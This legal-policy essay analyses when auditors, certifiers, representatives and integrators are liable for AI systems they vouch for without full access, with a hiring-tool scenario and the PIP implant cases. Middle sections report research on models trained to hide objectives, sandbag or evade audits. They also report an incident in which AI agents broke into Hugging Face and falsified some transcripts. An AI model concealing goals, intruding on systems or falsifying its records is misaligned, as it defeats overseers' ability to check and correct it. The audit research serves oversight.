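# Liability of intermediaries who vouch for AI systems they cannot inspect

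## Who vouches for AI systems, and what they vouch for

Most people affected by an AI system never deal with the company that made it. Other firms stand in between. One may have tested the system, another approved it for sale, another agreed to represent its foreign maker, and another built it into a larger product. These firms are intermediaries, whose names or approval help the system reach the people it affects. Often they have never seen the model's inner workings, its training data or its test records. The legal question is when an intermediary has to pay for harm the system causes, and the practical question is whether making it pay leads to safer systems.

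Scholars of financial markets call auditors, credit rating agencies and the banks that bring a company to the stock exchange "gatekeepers", because investors know little about the company and these firms can block a fraud by refusing to cooperate. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) extends the term to those who monitor, validate or certify compliance with AI laws. She finds three groups in the market: established audit firms, small newcomers that often specialise in one technical question or one statute, and bodies with public accreditation.

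Suppose that in the spring of 2028 an employer in Munich rejects an applicant whose CV has a two-year gap because of illness. The employer's recruitment software had ranked her near the bottom. A German firm sells the software, but the ranking comes from a tool that an American company built on its own model and first put on the market that year. The American company has no office in the EU, so it has appointed a small firm in Dublin to deal with the authorities on its behalf. A three-person audit firm tested the tool for bias and reported finding none. It later turns out that the tool marks down any long gap in a CV, which puts people who have been seriously ill at a disadvantage. Whom can the applicant sue?

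The employer is the obvious defendant. Discrimination law binds employers however they choose their staff, and Langenbucher counts the EU's employment equality directive of 2000 among the "old" laws that now also apply to decisions shaped by AI. Whether the applicant can hold anyone else liable depends first on what each of the other firms vouched for.

### Four assertions

An auditor, an outside firm paid to examine an AI system or its maker, states what its testers observed on a particular date, with particular inputs and a particular level of access. That finding can be true but useless to the applicant. If the American company asked only for a comparison of men and women, the audit firm could honestly report no bias without having looked at illness. The EU's AI Act does not require the maker of a hiring tool to get an outside audit, so the client usually decides what the auditor examines.

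A notified body asserts more: that the system meets the legal requirements for sale. It is an organisation, usually private, that an EU state has designated to assess products before they reach the market. Where the law requires a notified body, the maker cannot lawfully sell the product without its certificate. The applicant in Munich has no notified body to sue, because hiring tools do not need one.

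The firm in Dublin is an authorised representative, and it asserts roughly that the paperwork exists. It can carry out its duties under the AI Act without running the tool. It must check that the provider (whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) has drawn up the technical documentation and the declaration of conformity and has carried out the right assessment procedure. It must then keep the documents available to the authorities for ten years.

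The German software firm is an integrator, meaning it builds another firm's AI model into its own product. It asserts that the product works, regardless of who made the parts. This is the widest of the four promises, and an integrator may have to make it while only able to send the model inputs and read the outputs.

### Why the documents do not settle it

An engineer can use a lift's drawings and the strength of its cable to calculate the load at which the cable will snap, but there is no comparable calculation for a trained model. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts step by step until the outputs fit the examples in the training data. Nobody writes down the rule by which the finished tool will rank applicants, so no file contains it. The technical documentation covers the data, the training method and the model's scores on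 the tests its maker chose. Two training runs with the same data and settings, but different random starting values, can produce models that score alike on those tests and have documentation that looks the same, yet rank a particular applicant differently.

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built an experimental tool for rating job applicants and found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. Amazon's engineers made it neutral to that word, but they had no guarantee that it would not sort candidates unfairly in other ways, and the company abandoned the project. A careful reader of the training records would have noticed that most of the CVs came from men and could have suspected a problem, but could not have told which words would count against an applicant.

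Running a model gives better evidence than reading about it, so the degree of access matters a great deal to anyone who vouches for one. But testing has limits, some of them statistical. Suppose the audit firm submits 1,000 applications from people with a history of illness and sees no wrongful rejections. If the true rate of wrongful rejection were 0.3%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 0.3%. Across 200,000 such applications a year, there could still be as many as 600 wrongful rejections. The calculation also assumes that the test applications resemble the real ones and that nobody changes the system afterwards, though integrators often do, for instance by showing recruiters only the top fifty names.

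### The legal basics

Under fault liability, usually negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it was careless or worse. Under strict liability it pays whether or not it was careless. In the EU the maker of a defective kettle that injures its owner has long been strictly liable, however good its quality control. From 9 December 2026, the same rule applies to makers of apps and AI tools (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the new rules let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume the defect or the link.

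Strict liability for products covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological injury), damage to property, and the loss of privately used data. A rejected job application is none of these, so unless the rejection made her ill, the applicant in Munich has no claim under the new product rules against the American company or anyone else. If the same chain of firms had sold software for reading X-rays, a patient whose tumour it missed would have had a claim without having to prove carelessness. Much of the harm that people fear from high-risk AI, such as unfair treatment in hiring, credit or education, is also not covered.

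The applicant also has no contract with the auditor, the representative or the software firm. The American company hired the audit firm and can sue it for bad work, and the employer bought the recruitment software and can complain to the seller. But the applicant generally has to show that the firm she is suing owed her a duty of care, or that it broke a rule meant to protect people like her. Courts find such a duty more readily when carelessness physically injures someone than when it only costs them money. Some legal systems, including Germany's, also let certain outsiders rely on a contract whose parties owed them protection.

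Causation is harder to prove against an intermediary than against a maker, because the intermediary did not create the defect. The claimant has to show that a careful examination would have found the defect and that finding it would have prevented the harm. If there was a 60% chance that a careful audit would have caught the penalty for CV gaps, and a 70% chance that the American company would then have fixed it before sale, the chance that proper care would have spared the applicant is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. An English court would reject the claim even though the auditor was careless, because the claimant must show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. A German court normally requires even stronger proof.

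If several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can usually collect the whole sum from any one of them. This is called joint and several liability, or joint liability for short. The firm that paid has recourse, a right to recover the others' shares. Suppose the damage is €20,000, and the American company is four-fifths responsible and the auditor one-fifth. The applicant may take all €20,000 from the auditor, who then has a claim for €16,000 against the American company. If that company is bankrupt or out of reach of a European court, the auditor bears the entire loss. So an intermediary's exposure depends a good deal on whether the firm it vouched for is solvent.

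### CE marking and self-assessment

The EU regulates high-risk AI systems much as it regulates toys and lifts. The legislation sets requirements, and the maker demonstrates through a conformity assessment that the product meets them. The maker then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The mark is the maker's own statement, and no authority grants it. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so a mark without a number means that the maker assessed the product alone.

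Self-assessment will be the common case for AI. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the German Accreditation Body, the public authority that assesses and monitors private certifiers in Germany, sets out which procedure applies to which kind of system. The AI Act's Annex III lists eight high-risk areas of use, among them employment, education and law enforcement. In seven of them, the provider must follow an internal procedure with no notified body. Its own staff verify that its quality management system complies, compare the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirm that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes face recognition, the provider may still assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards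 or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body. A provider can also conclude that its system does only a narrow preparatory task and so is not high-risk.

Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Without a standard, intermediaries such as auditors and notified bodies have to decide for themselves what, say, "appropriate" accuracy means for a tool that ranks people.

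AI inside a product that already has its own EU safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing assessment procedure, with the AI requirements added. Such a system is classified as high-risk only if the older law already requires a third-party check of the product. Jacobs and colleagues object to this condition because those laws were not written with the particular risks of AI in mind. In the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the EU's legislators kept the condition and added that a manufacturer need not choose a third-party assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system. They also added machinery to the group of products, such as vehicles, to which the Act's own conformity assessment does not apply.

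### The timetable

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force in August 2024. It is a safety law that authorities enforce with fines, and it gives injured people no general right to damages. The Commission had meant to fill that gap with a new Product Liability Directive for defective products and an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew that proposal in October 2025, which leaves claims like the applicant's against the auditor to national law and national rules of proof.

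The argument has since reopened. In October, Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported a split among EU lawmakers over bringing such rules back.

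The AI Act's schedule has also slipped. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, whose official text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, came into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III areas, including hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The requirements for AI in products with their own safety law start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The duty to appoint an authorised representative for a high-risk system is delayed with them. Systems already on the market when the requirements start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the American company had launched its tool in the autumn of 2027 and left the design unchanged, it would never have had to assess the tool's conformity,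 and the firm in Dublin would have had no paperwork to vouch for.

The Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies sooner, to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (a corrigendum changed the date from 9 December). Member states must write it into national law by 9 December. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so as of August. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too. The Bundestag passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Januschewsky found on 4 December that Austria had finished consulting on a ministry draft but had no government bill before parliament.

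The national versions will also differ on whether a maker escapes liability when the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, which matters for models nobody can fully inspect. The directive normally allows this defence. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping it, except for genetic engineering, while Finland will continue to exclude it. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person cannot sue a company on the directive itself, because directives bind states, not private firms. The person can still sue under the old national law, which courts must read in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, and may have a claim against the state for being late.

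## What an intermediary can learn at each level of access

An intermediary may be ignorant about an AI system because the provider did not let it look, because it lacked the skill to understand what it saw, or because nobody, including the developer, yet knows how to establish what it is vouching for. If the applicant in Munich sues the audit firm for carelessness, she has to say what a careful firm would have done instead, and the answer depends on the kind of ignorance. A firm without access could have pressed for access, turned the job down, or stated in its report what it had not seen. A firm without the skill should not have taken the work. If no method could have revealed the defect, the firm was not careless in missing it, though it may still be at fault for writing that the defect was absent.

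Lack of skill is an easily underrated obstacle, because checking an AI system against the law takes both technical and legal expertise. Langenbucher calls this an interdisciplinary translation problem and thinks it distinguishes AI compliance review from a classical audit. An engineer may measure a hiring tool's scores correctly without knowing that a penalty for long illness can amount to disability discrimination, while a lawyer who knows this may not know which test would show it.

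The categories are harder to keep apart when the developer itself missed the defect. Suppose the American company's tool ranks CVs sensibly except when a long gap, an unusual date format and the name of a clinic appear together, as they do in one CV in 50,000. The company tested 20,000 CVs before launch. The chance that none had the combination is 0.99998 to the power of 20,000, or about 67%, so an honest and competent developer would probably have missed it. This makes the defect look like a fact nobody could establish, even though testing 150,000 CVs would have given a 95% chance of meeting the combination at least once. The obstacle was the testing budget, so a court can ask whether a reasonable firm would have spent more. Finding the defect would also have taken the skill to notice one bad ranking among 150,000.

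Others may be able to find a defect that the developer missed. The employer sees real rejections that the developer never sees, and an outside tester may try inputs that the developer's engineers did not think of. The developer's failure to find a defect is therefore some evidence that a careful auditor would have missed it too, but it isn't conclusive. The Product Liability Directive's defence for undiscoverable defects likewise depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what the particular maker knew.

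Some defects seem impossible to detect for now. A model may behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a flaw that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. If neither access nor skill would have revealed the defect, the applicant cannot show that a careful examination would have spared her. She may still have a claim over what the audit firm wrote. If the firm wrote "The tool does not discriminate", it claimed knowledge that nobody had, whereas "We found no difference in 500 pairs of CVs on 3 March" would stay true whatever the tool did later.

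### Kinds of access

Much of the later literature takes its terms from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). When it was written, outside auditors of the leading AI systems could, as far as the public knew, do little more than send queries and read some summary documents.

With black-box access, auditors send the system inputs of their choice and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each word it might produce next. White-box access gives auditors full access to the model's internals: its parameters (also called weights), its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (which show how a small change in an input or a parameter would shift the output). They can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further,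 to look for abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. In a variant that Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, auditors can run any computation they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. It is independent of access to the model itself, so an auditor may have all of a company's records but no way to run the model, or have the weights but no records.

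With documents-only access, the intermediary reads only what the provider chose to write down. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill sometimes get nothing else. The authorised representative in Dublin is in the same position. It can check whether the accuracy figures on two pages match, but not whether they are true.

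How much an auditor gains from deeper access depends on the defect. The documents on the American tool, like the training records of Amazon's experimental one, could at most make a careful reader suspicious. With black-box access, an auditor can write pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year gap and compare the rankings. This would expose the penalty within an afternoon, if somebody thought to test for gaps. With the training data, an auditor could see that past recruiters had rejected people with gaps and would know what to test. With the weights, an auditor could search for an internal signal that responds to gaps, which might reveal the problem even if nobody had suspected it.

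Casper and colleagues object to relying on queries alone because there are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. It exposes no proprietary code or data, it costs little, and the same standard test can be used on systems built in very different ways, before or after release. They also value the evidence it provides, because an output the auditor obtained by querying the system definitely came from that system, while a finding about its code or data does not establish how the finished system behaves. The two papers agree more than the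 first one's title suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. They would add further access where the question requires it, but they think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary.

For liability, it is useful to treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for example that gaps don't affect the tool's output, and rejects it only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true. Choosing the presumption is like allocating the burden of proof in court. The threshold for rejecting it helps determine how often the auditor will fail a fair tool or pass an unfair one.

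Suppose the auditor has the tool rank 20 pairs of CVs, and reports bias only if the version with the gap ranks lower in at least 15. A tool that ignores gaps would be wrongly reported as biased about 2% of the time. But if the tool prefers the CV without the gap in 60% of pairs, this audit will detect the bias only about 13% of the time. With 500 pairs and a 5% risk of a false report, it would detect the same bias more than 99% of the time. Either audit could lead to a report of "no evidence of bias", so readers need to know the number of pairs to judge how strong that finding is.

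### Experiments that vary access

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use to train such models, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective then investigated the model. Three found the objective by analyzing the model's internals, probing it in conversation and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed.

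That result is weaker evidence for white-box access than its citations suggest. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered, and only four teams took part. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game involving models that deliberately underperform on tests. Black-box access was again not enough to identify those models.

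In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat the experiment more often than human teams allow. They built 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or fictional documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked, using two methods, one stricter than the other. The agent questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

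With only a chat window, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised that to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied opening passages and had the target model continue them as plain text, outside the usual question-and-answer format. Tools that inspected or altered the internals did worse. On models trained on fictional documents with the milder concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter concealment training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

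How the models were trained affected the agent's success more than which tool it used. Across all tools, its success rate averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat the plain chat window by more than about two points. An auditor that validated its methods on the easiest group would have greatly overestimated what it could find. The low success rate on the hardest group, with ten guesses allowed, also bears on whether liability could give an auditor much reason to search harder.

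Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent can fail to use the access it has. The agent ignored a tool for continuing plain text in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it investigated a model trained to cheat on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers, one internal tool identified features related to competitive programming formats, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. In another case, the planted behaviour was a tone that grew more excited as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this outright, but the agent mistook it for flattery. More capable agents may avoid some of these failures, since the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a limited budget.

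The results conflict less with those of Marks and colleagues than they seem to. No agent in AuditBench received the training data, so the experiment did not test outside-the-box access. The winning tools also needed more access than a customer normally gets, since an ordinary chat window does not let the user make a model continue raw text. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with a short burst of extra training, which may have left traces that are easier to find than those of a defect that arose gradually.

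Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked whether an auditor can make up for poor access with more queries or more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit, and varied the depth of the probe's access to the model, the number of queries it could use, and its size.

In one task, the probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes of moderate size and above, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs. New York City's Local Law 144 requires this sort of finding in a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring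 tools, and an auditor with enough queries can support it without seeing the weights.

In a second task, the probe had to detect when the client, the developer, answered a query with the model's response to a different, carefully chosen input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, access to the last internal layer added 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added another 0.05.

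This qualifies the argument that Cen made with Alur two years earlier. An output is reliable evidence about the system only if the auditor knows that it came from the system. An audit firm that sends its test CVs to an address the client controls has only the client's word that the outputs came from the system it is auditing. The firm could avoid this problem without access to the weights by buying the product anonymously and testing the purchased copy, but it would then have to pay for its queries and could not compare versions.

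The last task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A response counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. With 3,000 sample conversations and no view of the internals, the probe scored 0.90. With only 100 conversations and one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 conversations and one layer, 0.98. Access to more layers added 0.01 or less on average. If that held generally, a company could give auditors access to only one layer, and their tests would work almost as well as with access to every layer.

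This result probably does not hold generally. Probes of one of the four models, Mistral's, kept improving as they were given deeper layers. More seriously, the probes failed on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie the probes did about as well as guessing. Extra data often made this worse, presumably because the probes learned the peculiarities of their training examples. An intermediary that certified a chatbot as honest based on such a detector would be vouching for something that nobody can yet establish, even with good access and competent staff.

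### What evidence each assertion needs

The access an intermediary should have had depends on what it asserted. The table lists assertions from narrowest to most ambitious, with the minimum access that could support each one if the intermediary uses that access well.

| Assertion | Evidence it needs | Least access | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The file is complete" | The technical documentation, the declaration of conformity and a checklist of what the law requires | Documents only | Whether the contents are true |
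| "The provider followed its own procedures" | Decision records, staff interviews, a repeat of some internal tests | Outside-the-box | Decisions and tests outside the sample |
| "On average, the tool scores men and women alike" | Several hundred or more queries with known groups, and a stated margin of error | Black-box | Other groups, combinations of traits, later changes |
| "The tool does not penalise gaps in a CV" | Matched pairs of CVs, enough of them to catch a small effect | Black-box, with training data to suggest what to test | Penalties that appear only in untested combinations |
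| "The system we tested is the one on sale" | Internal signals or a statistical signature to compare with the deployed system, or an independently bought copy | Grey-box, or an ordinary purchase | Changes made after the comparison |
| "The model cannot help with a serious cyberattack" | Tests of a version without safeguards, further training to draw out hidden ability, ample time | Fine-tuning and control over the safeguards | Better techniques for drawing the ability out |
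| "The model has no hidden objective" | Weights, training data, several independent methods and a long search | White-box and outside-the-box together | The assertion itself: a failed search supports only "we found none" |

An intermediary exposes itself to liability when it relies on a weaker kind of evidence than its assertion needs, however much access it has. The Dublin representative can safely rely on documents if it claims only that the documents exist. A notified body has a statutory right to ask for more, and an integrator has some legal claim to information from its suppliers. A private auditor has only the access its contract grants, so it has to limit its assertion to what that access can support or refuse to sign.

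### Graded assurance

Financial auditors state how strong their conclusion is, usually as "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system of four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

At Level 1, a small team spends a few weeks querying one system, with its safety filters on and off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. The auditors largely take the company's word. They can find obvious dangers and glaring gaps between policy and practice, but not intentional concealment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a typical conclusion would be that the auditors found no evidence, in three weeks of queries, that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

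A Level 2 audit takes months. Auditors interview staff and see some of the model's internals, unredacted safety documents, and samples of training logs and decision records. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. This can expose sloppiness and selective reporting, but the auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

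A Level 3 audit runs for years, with white-box access to every model, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision. It should catch most concealment. Level 4 would use tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware and several independent teams, and would be reliable even if the company were determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare Level 4 to the verification of arms control treaties and consider it infeasible today.

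They estimate the cost, with very high uncertainty, at $300,000 to $600,000 for Level 1, $1 million or more for Level 2 and several million dollars a year for higher levels. They want Level 1 to be the minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 to be a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. These prices are too high for the hiring tool in Munich, whose three-person audit firm would presumably charge a small fraction of them. The idea of levels would be easier to apply there than the procedures. A report that states its level also states its assumptions, so a court could see whether the auditor had promised to look for fraud or had merely accepted the client's statements.

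The proposal also addresses a problem that no amount of access to a single model would solve, which is that an auditor can accurately assess what it examined and still miss what matters. A company may submit its best-behaved system and run riskier ones elsewhere. It may change a filter, a set of instructions or a connected tool after the audit without changing the model. Components that are safe alone may be unsafe together. If the German software firm shows recruiters only the top fifty names, an auditor can infer little about who appears on that list from a finding about the American tool's average scores.

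The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for developing the market in AI auditing and testing services, lists access to information among the main obstacles for firms in that market, along with the quality of their work and the supply of skilled people. It proposes that a consortium of interested organisations work out what information these firms need. This is more modest than the four assurance levels and gives auditors no right to information, but it covers ordinary commercial auditors, whom the frontier proposals leave out.

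### What access costs the provider

Companies resist access partly for good reasons. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the product and can run it without the safeguards the developer built around it. Training data may contain personal information, and Cen and Alur point out that European data protection law lets even public authorities handle such information only as far as necessary and proportionate. An auditor who works for several competitors may carry one firm's methods to another. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain information.

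Query access has risks too. Goyal and colleagues list earlier research in which people with only a query interface worked out characteristics of a model, extracted parts of its training data or used its answers to train a competing model. Choosing black-box over white-box access therefore doesn't eliminate the risk, and providers already sell black-box access to anyone with a credit card.

Theft of the weights is the easiest of these dangers to reduce. De facto white-box access removes most of the risk, because the auditor submits programs to run on the model and receives only the results. Auditors can also work on the company's premises or on monitored, company-issued devices. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that keep data hidden even from the machine's operator, could prevent the auditor from copying the model and the company from seeing the tests. Anthropic and the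 UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, though so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Keeping the tests hidden from the company deserves more weight than it usually gets. A company that can watch the audit can train its model to pass, and the next audit's results will then reflect that training. Security measures that restrict only the auditor do not prevent this.

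What auditors remember is harder to control. Lawyers who handle mergers use "clean teams", people who may see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could give an advantage. AI companies have discussed comparable rules. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), the measures under discussion included having company employees observe outside evaluators at work and barring evaluators placed inside one company from working at another at the same time. The first protects secrets but lets the company watch the tests. The second would reduce the number of available evaluators in a field that already has few qualified people.

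No arrangement fully resolves the conflict over publication. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. An auditor might see everything and still be unable to explain its conclusion publicly. A third party relying on the report then has little to check it against, and an injured person trying to prove carelessness has few facts to plead unless a court orders disclosure.

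Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count a company's refusal to give access against it if the company lacks an adequate reason. The model comes from financial auditing standards, under which an auditor that cannot get sufficient evidence qualifies its opinion or declines to give one. This seems the most practical remedy for the ordinary intermediary because it needs no new technology and no consent from the provider, though it does need an auditor who can afford to lose the client.

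### What outside evaluators have received

Evaluators' access to AI models improved from a low base between 2024 and 2026. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into levels by what evaluators can see of the model, what information they receive and how long they have. It placed the best practice as of January 2026 at its second level. Some companies had let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data, adjust how a model picks its words, or see word probabilities. No company appeared to have disclosed substantial training data or given evaluators more than 20 business days, the minimum under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

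The most closely documented case came that July, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI. OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. With OpenAI's prior agreement, METR described its terms of access in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

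Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the two they had planned. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out how incomplete this was, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had access to the agents' messages to one another, spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, and received roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR took no payment.

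This was generous by the standards of the previous two years, and few evaluators had ever had outside-the-box access of this kind, but the restrictions were considerable. The researchers could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own staff too. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the terms of the engagement. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than a hundred. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the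 redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR had in principle asked for a fuller investigation, which would also trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned countermeasures would address the causes. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledged this could take weeks or months. OpenAI did not have to allow even the shorter investigation. Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on frontier AI, which covers only narrowly defined critical safety incidents.

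All three kinds of ignorance appear in METR's account. The missing model and the excluded questions were limits on access. METR also lacked the competence, or at least the capacity, to analyse the transcripts itself, because they were far too long to read. It gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable and which ran on one of the models involved in the incident. It could not rule out that these agents had misled it. Some facts may be unrecoverable. The agents in the incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, on a small scale that METR could spot, but a skilful enough falsification would have left no trace. METR disclosed all this and did not claim more than it had seen. It also admitted that, while drafting and negotiating the text, it had considered that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

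In September, the heads of several leading companies endorsed "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". More than a hundred researchers and practitioners then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose the nature of their access. Casper and colleagues had argued in 2024 that auditors should disclose their access, since nobody can interpret an audit result without knowing what the auditor could see.

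Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish, and that the companies choose who evaluates them. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. But he argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

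## Careless examination: the PIP breast implant cases

METR had to negotiate over what it could see at OpenAI, but TÜV Rheinland, the German company that certified the breast implants of the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), had legal powers to inspect its client. As PIP's notified body, it could demand any relevant document, visit the factory unannounced and order tests there. It still announced its visits, and PIP deceived it for more than seven years. Thousands of women have since sued TÜV Rheinland for examining PIP carelessly. Their cases are the main European precedent on what a certifier owes third parties when its client has lied to it.

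### The fraud

In October 1997, TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system, the written procedures meant to ensure that every product matches the approved design, and later renewed that approval three times. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also certified the design, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel from the American supplier NuSil. It did not test the implants themselves.

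From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. When auditors were due, employees hid the evidence. Inspectors from the French health products agency discovered the substitution during a two-day visit in March 2010, and PIP was in liquidation two weeks later. Because the implants tended to rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. PIP had sold about a million implants worldwide. A criminal court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

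PIP's collapse left TÜV Rheinland as the obvious solvent defendant, with no prospect of recourse.

### What the EU Court decided

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. According to the German courts' findings, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, all announced, and never inspected business records or ordered an examination of the implants. Two courts rejected her claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive on medical devices required of a notified body. The EU court answered in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually called *Schmitt*.

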